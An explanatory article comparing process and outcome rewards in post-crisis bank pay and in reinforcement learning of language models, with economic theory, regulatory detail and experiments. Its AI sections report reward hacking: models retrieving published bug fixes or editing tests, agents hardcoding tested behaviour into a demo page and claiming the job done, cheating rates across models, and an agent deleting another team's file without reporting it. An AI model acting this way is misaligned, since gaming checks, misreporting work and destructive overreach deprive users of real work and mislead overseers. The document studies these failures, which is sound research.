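# Rewarding the process rather than the outcome: evidence from bank conduct pay and AI training

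## What does it mean to reward the process rather than the outcome?

Rewarding the process means paying people, or training AI systems, according to how they do the work rather than the results they reach. Banks moved towards this after the global financial crisis and the misconduct cases that followed, when regulators pressed them to tie bonuses to behaviour as well as profit. AI developers came to the idea separately, while trying to get language models to reason soundly in mathematics. People in both fields worry that rewarding results alone will sometimes lead people or AI systems to achieve them by harmful means.

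Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, studied a bank that encouraged some of its loan officers, the employees who decide which applicants get credit, to find new business by paying them according to the volume of loans they made. These officers made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger, but the default rate also rose by 24%. The increase was hard to foresee from the paperwork because the observable characteristics of the approved loans had not changed. The officers were giving more weight to hard information (the figures in an application) and less to what they could learn about a borrower in other ways, and the bank's model for predicting defaults stopped working. An earlier draft, *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), attributed the losses to lax approvals and aggressive loan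 terms, and found that bad loans were more common among those made at the end of the month.

Something similar happens when a language model learns to write software. *PreciseCoder* (2026) describes a common method at leading AI labs, in which the developer gives the model a programming task, runs its code against unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behavior), and uses pass or fail as the only reward. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, explains how this goes wrong. Its training tasks ask the model to repair real bugs that programmers have already fixed in public, and the tests check only the final state of the code. A model can therefore pass by finding the published fix, or try to pass by editing the tests. In one batch, about 4% of attempts retrieved a ready-made solution, and these passed 72% of the time, compared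 with 60% for all attempts. Tampering with the tests was about as common but did little to help, because the team had already hardened the environment against it.

The damage is easier to see in finished work. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, to rebuild a data table as a library that other programmers could use in their projects. When the agents could not see the results of the 222 tests, they built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In 11 further runs, the agents ran the tests as they worked and passed 221 or 222. But in seven of these runs, the agent wrote some or all of the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page and left the matching parts of the library unused or missing. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no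 library, though the agent's closing message described the job as done.

### Proxies and harmful optimisation

In both cases, the reward depends on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the person setting the reward wants. The bank wanted profitable lending and counted loans, while the developers wanted working software and counted passed tests. Proxies like these are decent guides at first, since most loans are repaid and most code that passes its tests works. They become worse guides once people or training algorithms optimize hard for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

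Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, express this as a "proxy gap". If V is the true value of a piece of work and R is the reward it earns, the gap is V − R. A gap does no harm by itself. The trouble starts when pressure to raise R shifts behaviour towards work with a higher R and a lower V. That is harmful optimisation: raising the rewarded measure by means that damage the thing it stands for. When an AI system does it, the usual name is reward hacking. (Usage varies at the edges. Ma and colleagues keep the term for flawed tests and do not apply it to their agents, because their tests were sound. The person who asked for a library is no better off for that.)

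An outcome reward depends only on the result, such as loans sold or a correct final answer, while a process reward depends on how the work was done, whatever the result. In AI the distinction became familiar through OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which compared feedback on a model's final answer with feedback on each step of its chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before the answer. To give feedback on that scale, the researchers trained a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps. They objected that judging answers alone "may reward an unaligned process", because a derivation with two errors that cancel out earns full marks. A loan officer's process reward would be pay that depends on verifying the borrower's income and explaining the terms, whether or not the borrower signs.

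### How a reward changes behaviour

A bonus affects decisions because the loan officer knows the rule before an application arrives. On a fixed salary, the officer earns the same whether they approve or reject a doubtful applicant, so the decision depends on their judgement, habits and wish to keep the job. With a bonus per loan, the officer earns money now for approving, while the bank loses money later if the borrower defaults. The officer therefore approves some doubtful applicants they would otherwise have rejected. They also have a reason to spend less time checking each borrower's accounts, since they could use that time to sign up another borrower. This can happen without the officer intending any harm or even noticing the change.

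Reinforcement learning, the method by which developers train models on rewards, does not need anticipation. The steps are roughly these:

1. The model makes many attempts at a task.
2. A grader, often just a program that runs tests, gives each attempt a score.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the outputs in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.
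4. The cycle repeats with new attempts from the adjusted model.

In AI training, the reward is a score used to adjust the model, not something the model keeps as a bank officer keeps a bonus. The adjustment applies to the whole attempt, so if an attempt passed because the model looked up the answer, looking up answers becomes more likely. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this "almost tautologically true". The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes it happening in practice. Developers removed the later code changes that contained the answers, along with the links to outside copies, but as the agent grew more capable, it still learned other commands for recovering the answers.

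The contrast with the loan officer is less sharp than this suggests, because today's models also respond to incentives that are only stated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it, and instructions that forbade gaming the test. Four of 68 agents cheated. Among agents whose instructions also included a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. No training took place in between, so the difference looks much more like a person's response to the terms of a bonus.

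### Three questions about a reward scheme

Any reward scheme sets what the reward depends on (the steps or the result), when performance is judged (immediately or years later), and what happens as a consequence (a higher score, a reward withheld, money taken back). A bank or an AI developer can change any one of these without changing the others. The changes are easy to confuse because reformers often make several at once and describe them all as rewarding good conduct.

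Suppose that instead of paying the loan officer's bonus when a loan is signed, the bank holds it back for three years, which is called deferral, and cancels it if the borrower defaults in that time, which is called malus. This is probably a better scheme, since repayment is much closer to what the bank wants than a signature is. But it still rewards only the outcome, even though the bank judges that outcome later. An officer who checked everything and an officer who checked nothing get the same bonus if both their borrowers repay.

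Or suppose the bank abolishes the bonus and pays a flat salary. The officer now earns the same however many loans he makes and however carefully he makes them, so the salary rewards neither process nor outcome. Harm may well fall. The experiment with loan officers added volume pay to a fixed salary, and its results suggest that removing volume pay would reduce harm. But the reduction would come from no longer rewarding the proxy, so it would not show whether paying for good conduct works. Real salaries also rarely remove every incentive, since a salaried officer still hopes for promotion and fears dismissal, and either can depend on sales or on conduct.

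| Scheme | What the reward depends on | When the judgement falls | What follows | Kind of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each loan signed | Result | At once | More pay | Outcome |
| Bonus held back, then cancelled if the borrower defaults | Result | Years later | Money withheld | Outcome |
| No bonus unless the officer's files meet a minimum standard (a conduct gateway) | Steps | Before the bonus is due | A closed gate | Process, on top of whatever sets the size of the bonus |
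| Bonus reclaimed because the officer concealed a borrower's debts | Steps | Years later | Money taken back | Process |
| Flat salary | Neither | Never | Nothing | Neither |
| Model scored on whether its code passes tests | Result | At once | Higher or lower score | Outcome |
| Model scored on each step of its reasoning | Steps | At once | Higher or lower score | Process |

Taking back a bonus that has already been paid, as in the fourth row, is called clawback. Terms like this describe what happens to the money but not why. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that issues standards for financial regulation, published guidance on pay and misconduct in 2018 that covers cuts to the current year's bonus, malus and clawback. It distinguishes these tools by timing, separating incentives for good conduct before the event from adjustments after it. A bank can claw back a bonus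 because a loan went bad or because the officer broke a rule, so one has to check the trigger to know whether the pay depends on the outcome or the process.

Many schemes base rewards on both the outcome and the process. The Qwen Team kept pass or fail as the main reward for its coding model and added a penalty for attempts whose logs contained, for instance, a search for the published fix.

### Two hard cases

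The choice between rewarding the process and rewarding the outcome matters mainly when careful work leads to bad results or careless work to good ones. Otherwise, both approaches give the same rewards.

Suppose the officer skips a required check on a borrower's income, and the borrower repays every instalment. Under an outcome reward the officer would get full pay, but under a process reward the officer would get nothing, or lose some pay, although nobody has lost any money. The argument for this is that an officer who skips the check whenever a borrower seems sound will sooner or later approve one who isn't, so the rule makes sense across many applicants even if it looks petty in a single case. But a measure of process is a proxy, just as an outcome is, and the argument holds only if the check helps predict repayment. If it doesn't, the bank is paying officers to follow a useless procedure.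 Even a useful check can become a form that officers fill in without looking at the borrower.

People who test AI systems face the same problem when they decide what counts as cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, classifies behaviour as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or takes an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. A model that looks up the published fix for a bug, against the rules, and installs it has cheated, even though the resulting code may be perfectly good. Whether this is also harmful optimisation depends on what the score was for. A user who only wanted the bug fixed has lost nothing, but a developer who wanted to teach the model to debug has strengthened the wrong skill.

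The opposite mismatch occurs when a careful loan goes bad. Suppose the officer checked the borrower's income and debts properly, but the borrower then fell ill and lost the business. If the bonus depends on repayment, the officer loses it for reasons outside the officer's control, but would still receive a bonus based on process. Such luck partly evens out over hundreds of loans, so a bank that judges results can reduce the unfairness by judging many loans together, except in a recession, when many careful loans fail at once.

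For a coding model, the counterpart is correct code that fails a faulty test, which *The Verification Horizon* calls a false negative. Repetition doesn't help, because the same faulty test rejects the same correct code every time, and training steadily pushes the model away from the honest answer. Agents can also turn away from honest code without any training. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing the work of six teammates who had all submitted honest code and failed, even though they had not been shown a cheat to copy. None of the agents who had seen no earlier work cheated.

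### How often AI agents cheat

AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tracker results of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20.

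The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a range from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. The companies' training also differs in many ways, so a finished model's low rate can't be credited to any one kind of reward. The count covers several kinds of behaviour, including tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

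## When does theory say that rewarding process should work better?

In economic theory, rewarding process works better than rewarding outcomes when an employer knows which steps are right and can tell whether an employee has taken them. If either condition fails, paying for results may do less damage, and sometimes it is best to pay no bonus at all. Most of this theory concerns the principal-agent problem, in which an employer cannot watch all of an employee's work and has to choose what to pay for.

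### What a second measure adds

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmstrom asked when an employer who already pays for results should also base pay on something else. His answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that the employer should add another measure if and only if it provides information about the employee's effort that the existing measures don't. If a is effort, x is the result and y is the additional measure, then y adds no information about effort when f(x, y | a) = g(x | a) · h(y | x), which means that once the employer knows the result, the probability of any particular y doesn't depend on effort.

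Suppose that 5% of a careful loan officer's loans default, and 10% of a careless officer's. A default is then twice as likely under the careless officer, but a repayment is only weak evidence of care, since 95% of the careful officer's loans and 90% of the careless officer's are repaid. Now suppose the bank also reviews the files, and finds a complete record of checks for 90% of the careful officer's loans and 30% of the careless officer's. A default with a complete file is one and a half times as likely under the careful officer (0.05 × 0.9 against 0.10 × 0.3). A repaid loan with an incomplete file is more than six times as likely under the careless officer (0.90 × 0.7 against 0.95 × 0.1). The file review therefore helps the bank recognize when a careful officer was unlucky or a careless one was lucky.

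Pay that depends on results exposes a bank officer to luck, and the bank has to pay extra to anyone who dislikes that risk. With a second measure of effort, the bank can reward effort just as strongly while exposing the officer to less luck. If the bank could observe effort perfectly, results would add no information about it, and the bank could base pay on process alone.

The principle is not specific to measures of process, though. Local unemployment would count as a useful measure, even though no officer can affect it, because a default in a boom is stronger evidence of carelessness than a default in a slump. Whether a loan is still performing three years later would also count. So the principle supports judging results later as much as it supports judging conduct. It also assumes that the extra measure costs nothing. Holmstrom's model gives the employee only one kind of effort, so it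 cannot represent an officer who neglects one duty to earn money on another, or who fills in the file without making the checks.

### An employee with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the employee several tasks to divide their attention between. Their running example was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covered, and preferred a fixed wage. (One teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had taken a shorter route in 1989 and passed her pupils the answers.)

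In the model, the employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a private cost C. The employer gains a benefit B from the work but sees only noisy measures of the effort, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of each measure. The employee adds effort to a task until the cost of a little more equals the rate. If the tasks don't interfere with one another and their measurement errors are unrelated, the best rate for task i is

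αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + r · Cᵢᵢ · σᵢ²)

where Bᵢ is the value of a little more effort on the task, r is the employee's dislike of risk, Cᵢᵢ is how steeply the cost of effort climbs, and σᵢ² is the noise in the measure. A noisier measure gets a lower rate, as one would expect.

The interesting case is a pair of tasks that compete for the employee's time, when the employer can't measure one of them at all. The best rate for the task it can measure becomes

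α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task becomes as the employee does more of the other. If it is positive, the second term in the numerator lowers the rate, and lowers it further when the unmeasured task is more valuable. The rate can reach zero or go negative, even when the employer measures the first task without error. If C₁₂ is negative, so that doing one task makes the other easier, the second term raises the rate, and the employer should pay more for the task it can measure. The formula applies only when the employee would do some of both tasks anyway, which Holmstrom and Milgrom think is realistic because people get some enjoyment from work up to a point.

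They push the argument furthest with the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice, and the job is worthless to the owner without those. If the builder can shift attention freely between the deadline and these other qualities, any bonus for finishing on time draws all of the builder's attention to the deadline. The owner therefore does best to pay a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Under a fixed price, the builder is willing to divide the effort as the owner asks. If attention moved less freely, the best bonus would usually be small rather than zero.

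An employer can therefore get more of a neglected task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards that compete with it. Paying a loan officer for diligence and cutting the sales commission can both raise diligence, but only the first is a process reward. In the model, it can also help to split the job, so that one person does the easily measured tasks on strong incentives and someone else does the rest on weak ones. A bank could, for example, pay one employee by results for finding borrowers and have a salaried colleague decide whether to lend.

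### A worked example

A small version of the model shows how the two rewards interact. A loan officer chooses sales effort s and diligence d. The effort costs the officer ½(s² + d²) + ksd, where k measures how much the two get in each other's way. The bank pays b for each unit of sales and c for each unit of diligence. The officer stops adding effort when each rate equals the cost of a little more:

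b = s + kd and c = d + ks

Solving the two equations gives d = (c − kb)/(1 − k²) and s = (b − kc)/(1 − k²), as long as neither is negative.

Let b = 1 and k = 0.5. With no pay for diligence, the officer puts in one unit of sales effort and no diligence. Raising c to 0.2 or 0.4 changes nothing, because the pay for each unit of diligence is still too low to make up for the added strain and lost sales effort. The officer starts putting in diligence only when c exceeds k × b, which is 0.5 here and rises with the sales commission. At c = 1 the officer splits effort evenly, with s = d = 2/3. A bank that adds a modest conduct bonus to a generous commission may therefore see no change, and could wrongly conclude that officers don't respond to conduct pay.

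Suppose the officer can also fake diligence. This cosmetic compliance, g, might mean ticking boxes for checks that never happened or pasting the same note into every file. It costs the officer ½mg², and the bank can't distinguish it from real diligence, so it pays for d + g. The officer fakes until the marginal cost, mg, equals the rate, c, which gives g = c/m. With m = 2 and c = 1, g is 0.5, and measured diligence is about 1.17, of which 43% is cosmetic.

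| Sales rate b | Diligence rate c | Sales effort | Real diligence | Cosmetic compliance | Cosmetic share of measured diligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 53% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 43% |

The second row is the worst for a bank trying to learn whether its scheme works, because conduct scores rise and the entire rise is fake. In the last row, real diligence rises as much as in the third, but the bank achieves this by halving the commission rather than by paying more for conduct, and it loses far more sales. Someone who saw only the officer's diligence could not tell which reform had produced it.

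Faking also wastes effort. Suppose a unit of sales and a unit of diligence are each worth 1 to the bank. The joint gain to bank and officer is this value minus the officer's costs, since pay only moves money between them. Paying for sales alone yields a joint gain of 0.50. Adding c = 1 would raise that to 0.67 if officers were honest, but with faking it falls to 0.42, which is worse than not paying for diligence. If diligence is worth 2, perhaps because defaults are expensive, the joint gain is 1.08 with the conduct bonus and 0.50 without it. If faking costs the officer a quarter as much, with m = 0.5, three-quarters of the measured diligence is fake at c = 1. So the case for conduct pay depends heavily on how hard the measure is to fake, and a bank would rarely know that in advance. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same general conclusion, that when employees can manipulate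 a measure, the employer should weaken the incentive until the waste balances the extra real work.

### When the employer doesn't know the right steps

In the example, both the officer and the bank know what diligence is. But an employer can often see that someone is busy without knowing whether they are doing the right thing. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, argued that employers pay for results in this situation.

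The paper's example is a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells the manager there what to do, checks that it gets done, and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it doesn't know which suppliers, methods or officials matter. It leaves the decisions to the local manager and ties pay to the project's profit, because it has no better way to align the manager's choices with its interests. The older theory predicted the reverse, since profits in Armenia depend more on luck and a risk-averse manager would want protection from that risk.

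In the formal version, an employee can work on one of several activities and knows how much each would yield, while the employer knows only the averages. The employee also gets a small personal benefit from a favourite activity. An employee who is paid for effort and free to choose picks the favourite, while one who is paid for output picks the most productive activity. If there are two activities whose yields vary independently around the same mean with standard deviation σ, choosing the better one raises the expected yield by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. With three activities, the gain rises to about 0.85σ. Paying for output is better when the gain exceeds the extra cost of measuring output plus a small amount to compensate the employee for giving up the favourite. The case for paying for results is therefore stronger when the work is less predictable and there are more ways of doing it.

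When an employer knows that some activities are bad but can't rank the others, it can forbid the bad ones, let the employee choose among the rest and still pay for effort. A rule against lending without proof of income similarly bans one practice without prescribing how to judge a borrower.

The evidence for the theory is decent but indirect. Among 11 studies of executives that Prendergast gathered, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers, farmers who keep a share of the crop, found larger shares where returns were more variable. DeVaro and Kurtulus (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority*, tested the theory on a 1998 survey of British workplaces. They found that incentive pay was more common where workers had more freedom, and that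 workers had more freedom where risk was higher. Once they accounted for that freedom, the data also better fitted the older prediction that risk should weaken incentives.

Prendergast's conclusion reverses if results become easier to distort as the work becomes less predictable. A surgeon whose pay depends on death rates can improve them by turning away the sickest patients. Colleagues would notice that with appendectomies, which follow well-known standards, but might not with experimental surgery. When distortion grows fast enough with uncertainty, the employer should pay for results in predictable work and for effort in unpredictable work. There is no simple rule, because overseers of novel work know least about the right steps and also find false results hardest to spot. Which problem grows faster is an empirical question, and the answer could easily differ between mortgages, complex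 derivatives and computer code.

### Waiting for better information

If early results are misleading, a bank can delay pay until it knows more. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2014), in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, modelled an employee who both wins business and exercises diligence. The bank sees the new business at once but learns about the diligence only gradually. However, the employee values a pound in five years at much less than a pound today, so a bank that waits has to promise more to get the same effort.

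An invented example shows how this produces a best date for the bonus. Suppose careful loans default at 2% a year and careless ones at 6%, and careful checking costs the officer £100 of effort per loan. The bank pays a bonus only if the loan is still sound on a chosen date, and the officer discounts future pay by 15% a year. After one year, checking has raised the officer's chance of the bonus by 4 percentage points, so the bonus must be about £2,940 to make checking worthwhile. After five years the gap is 17 points, and about £1,330 is enough, even with five years of discounting. After ten years the gap is 28 points, but the officer now values each pound at under 20 pence, so the bonus must rise to about £1,820. If the bank could choose the date itself, it would probably wait about five years.

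A law that forces a bank to defer pay for longer makes diligence more expensive to encourage, so the bank may encourage less of it. But the law also delays pay for winning business. If the bank has to hold that pay back anyway, making it depend on how the loans perform costs little extra, and diligence may rise. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, mandatory deferral can raise or lower diligence, depending on how important winning business is.

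*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, by the same economists, examines how deferral rules of different strictness affect a manager's effort to control risk. Moderate deferral reliably increases that effort only if the manager has a good enough alternative to the job. Otherwise its effect depends on how quickly information arrives. Strict deferral always backfires in the model. The manager's alternative may matter partly because a bank competing with good offers elsewhere has to make up for the delay with a larger bonus, and a larger bonus that depends on results is a stronger incentive.

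A deferred bonus of this kind is still an outcome reward, so the theory leaves open whether paying for conduct works. It also assumes that the bank would choose a sensible delay for its own profits. A regulator might want more diligence than that delay produces if other people bear part of the losses. Experiments and field studies have tried to find out how deferral affects what bankers actually do.

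### Formal results on training AI systems

Machine learning researchers have also asked whether a model needs more examples to learn from final results than from scores for each step. It seems that it should, because a single mark at the end of a failed 50-step solution doesn't show which step went wrong.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the disadvantage of knowing only the total reward is smaller than it looks. Their algorithm takes many attempts with known totals and looks for a rule that scores each step so that the scores add up to those totals. This is like working out a shop's prices from receipts that list the items but show only the total price, which is possible with enough different baskets. The algorithm then uses the rule to fill in the missing step scores and passes the data to any method designed for step-by-step rewards.

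With N recorded attempts of H steps each, the error in estimating how well any new policy (a way of choosing steps) would perform is, up to a constant, at most

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

where |R| is the number of scoring rules under consideration and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Doubling the number of steps therefore calls for up to eight times as many attempts to keep the same guarantee. That's a real cost, but it grows as a power of the length and not exponentially, which is what the authors mean when they call outcome supervision "no more statistically difficult" up to polynomial factors.

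The important assumption is in C, which measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step in a given situation and how often the recorded attempts include that step in that situation. If the new policy does something the data never contain, C is infinite and the result guarantees nothing. Earlier analyses needed the data to cover whole sequences of steps, which is far harder. Twenty yes-or-no decisions make about a million possible sequences but only 40 individual choices. Covering individual steps is easier only if different sequences pass through the same situations. In a chain of thought, the situation at each step normally includes everything the model has written so far, so chains that differ at one step share no later situations, and covering every step comes close to covering every chain. Step-by-step supervision needs the same kind of coverage,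 so its comparison with outcome supervision still holds, but the guarantee may be weak for both.

For the question of harm, a more important assumption is that the outcome reward equals the sum of the true rewards for the steps, as Jia and colleagues define it. A bad step therefore always lowers the total, even if later steps make up for it. Reward hacking breaks this assumption. When a coding model passes by looking up the published fix, the total is as high as for honest work, so no number of totals can show that the lookup was wrong. The theorem shows that outcome rewards can teach a model what the outcome measures. A process reward may supply what the outcome misses, which is the informativeness principle in a different setting.

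Developers who can check answers automatically or have a model finish a half-completed solution many times can score each step by its advantage, which is how much the step raises the expected final reward compared with what the model would typically do at that point. Jia and colleagues also prove that a reward model built on the advantages of any policy leads to the best outcomes, whereas scoring steps by the expected final reward itself can lead to worse ones. This method provides step scores without paying people to label steps. Developers call the result a process reward model, but its scores come from outcomes, so a step that helps the model cheat successfully gets a high score.

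Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, showed that maximising the process reward is sure to preserve the best outcomes if and only if, at every point the agent might reach, every action that is optimal for the process reward is also optimal for the final outcome. An action is optimal for the process reward if it can still lead to the highest expected total of step rewards, assuming the agent acts as well as possible towards that goal from then on. Optimal actions for the final outcome are defined in the same way. The condition depends on which actions have the highest expected totals, not on the size of individual step scores. Actions tied for the highest process total must all be optimal for the outcome, because an agent that is indifferent between a good action and a bad one may take the bad one.

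A developer who wants to encourage care can easily break this condition. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each extra check reduces that by 5% because checks take time, and the developer adds 0.1 per check. An agent that already knows the answer gets 1 for giving it immediately and 1.05 for checking once more first. One safe alternative is potential-based shaping. The developer gives every situation a number, such as the estimated chance that the agent's current best answer is right, and rewards each step by the change in that number. A pointless check leaves the number unchanged, so it earns no reward. If every finished task has the same final number, the changes along any path from the same start add up to the same total, so these rewards can guide the agent without altering which path is best.

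Wu and colleagues also tested this in a small artificial task where an agent chooses which tools to consult before guessing a hidden target. They could calculate the best strategy for this task exactly. Models trained with different rewards learned different decision rules. When the researchers made the step rewards rank actions more as the outcome did, the models' decisions also moved closer to that ranking. The differences persisted in a pretrained language model when the researchers reworded the task.

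A process reward that satisfies the condition leaves the same action on top as the developer's outcome measure does, even if that action is rewriting the tests. To reduce reward hacking, a process reward has to break the condition, so that wrong actions that score well on the outcome measure score badly overall. The developer therefore has to know which actions are wrong, which is Prendergast's problem again. The developer also needs step scores that a model can't earn just by looking careful. Whether trained models game those scores has to be tested in experiments.

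### What accountability does to people's judgement

Psychologists have compared people who must answer to someone for how they decided with people who must answer for how things turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews these experiments, most of which favour process. In one of the best known, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to estimate probabilities about the attitudes of others. The process group expected an interview about how they had reached their judgements, while the outcome group could earn money for accuracy. The process group's probabilities were better calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. A common explanation is that answering for results creates stress without showing people how to do better, whereas answering for method directs their attention to the evidence.

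Whether process accountability helps depends on the task. In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that it consistently improved judgement in simple tasks, where people can weigh each piece of information separately. It gave no such advantage in more complex tasks, where the right judgement depends on how the pieces combine.

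Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory version resembles a workplace. In most of the experiments, people didn't know what their evaluators thought a good procedure was, so the safest strategy was to think hard and consider every side. An employee with a rulebook has the easier option of following it and pointing to it afterwards. Part of the benefit could also come from the interview itself, which may have made people in the process groups feel that someone valued their opinions, while many in the outcome groups just got a payment.

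A much longer experiment avoided some of these problems. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015 within a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence services. It included 1,850 volunteers and 137 questions about world events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by the end of 2014. The researchers gave all forecasters in the main comparison the same training in good practice and randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally.

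The process score was probably designed more carefully than most conduct scorecards. Half of it measured habits that had correlated with accuracy over the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from ratings by fellow forecasters outside the competition. About 11 of them rated each written justification for its usefulness and its application of the training. People in the process group knew the general method but not the exact formula, which would have made the score harder to game.

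Outcome accountability still produced the most accurate forecasts when each group's forecasts were averaged. The outcome group had a Brier score of 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group, on a scale from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for confident and wrong ones. The gap between outcome and process was 0.23 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a small effect by the usual convention. For individual forecasters, the gap was smaller still and disappeared on one of two measures of accuracy. Individuals in the outcome and process groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones.

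A separate group that was not held accountable did worse, at 0.41, but its members had been recruited differently and had no training, so that comparison is less reliable. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis from the University of Pennsylvania, found that holding people accountable for their judgements mostly failed to improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

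Bad guidelines don't fully explain the tournament result, because in all three groups, people who reported using the recommended practices more often made better forecasts. The process group had the strongest reason to use those practices but was the least accurate, perhaps because its members had less reason to look for anything the guidelines had missed. Its justifications did help other people, who changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of encounters with them, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's. In both cases, about 85% of the changes were improvements.

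This experiment came close to the conditions in which Prendergast's theory favours paying for results. Nobody knew the best way to forecast, the questions had clear answers, and those answers arrived often enough to learn from. The measure was also unusually hard to manipulate, because forecasters could not bring about the events they predicted, such as an annexation. A loan officer, by contrast, can raise sales by approving bad loans. The experiment is therefore better evidence about skill than about harmful optimisation.

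## What did bank pay reforms change, and which parts reward process?

The reforms after the global financial crisis mainly changed when bankers receive their bonuses and how long banks can withhold or reclaim them. Regulators also told banks to consider how staff had behaved, but usually let each bank decide how much that should count. The reforms therefore did more to delay the judgment of results than to reward process.

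### From losses to misconduct

The FSB issued its first international principles on bank pay in 2009. Traders and lenders had earned large bonuses on profits that later turned into losses, so the FSB focused on the risks staff took and when their bonuses were paid. It suggested that banks defer 40% to 60% of the bonuses of senior staff and other significant risk-takers for at least three years, and pay more than half of those bonuses in shares or similar instruments.

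Misconduct was a different problem because it can be profitable for years. A bank that sells customers insurance they can't use receives the income immediately and may not face complaints until much later. In 2015, after a series of misconduct cases, the FSB started the programme that led to its 2018 guidance, which contains eight recommendations on governance, pay and supervision but no new principles.

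The UK's first pay code for large banks took effect in January 2010. Regulators added clawback in 2015 and lengthened deferral to seven years for the most senior managers in 2016. The European Union capped bonuses from 2014, at 100% of fixed pay or 200% if shareholders agreed. Unlike deferral, a cap weakens the reward for results by limiting how much anyone can earn from them. It also limits what a bank can pay for good conduct, since a conduct bonus counts towards the same cap.

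In the US, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has two relevant provisions. Section 954 covers bonuses based on incorrect accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, implemented it in 2022, and listed companies must now have policies for reclaiming the excess from their executives. Section 956 directs six agencies to prohibit bonus schemes that encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets, but the agencies have never finished that rule.

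Australia came closest to requiring a reward for process. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority began applying its standard CPS 511 to the largest banks in 2023. The standard requires them to give material weight to non-financial measures when setting bonuses, and to defer at least 60% of a chief executive's bonus over six years. But some non-financial measures, such as customer satisfaction, reward results rather than process. A lender could raise customer satisfaction by approving everyone who applies.

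### A bonus of £100,000, step by step

Suppose the manager of mortgage lending at a large UK bank has fixed pay of £150,000 and can earn a bonus of up to £100,000 for 2026. The bank's gateway and scorecard are hypothetical, but the bonus deferral follows the UK rules in force in late 2026. Those rules apply to "material risk takers", people whose decisions can significantly affect a bank's risk. Few ordinary loan officers qualify, so banks have more freedom over how they pay loan officers.

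At the end of the year, the manager's boss and the compliance department decide whether the manager has passed the conduct gateway. They look at disciplinary records, completed training and a sample of loan files. A manager who fails loses the whole £100,000, however profitable the loans were. Doing better than the minimum earns nothing extra.

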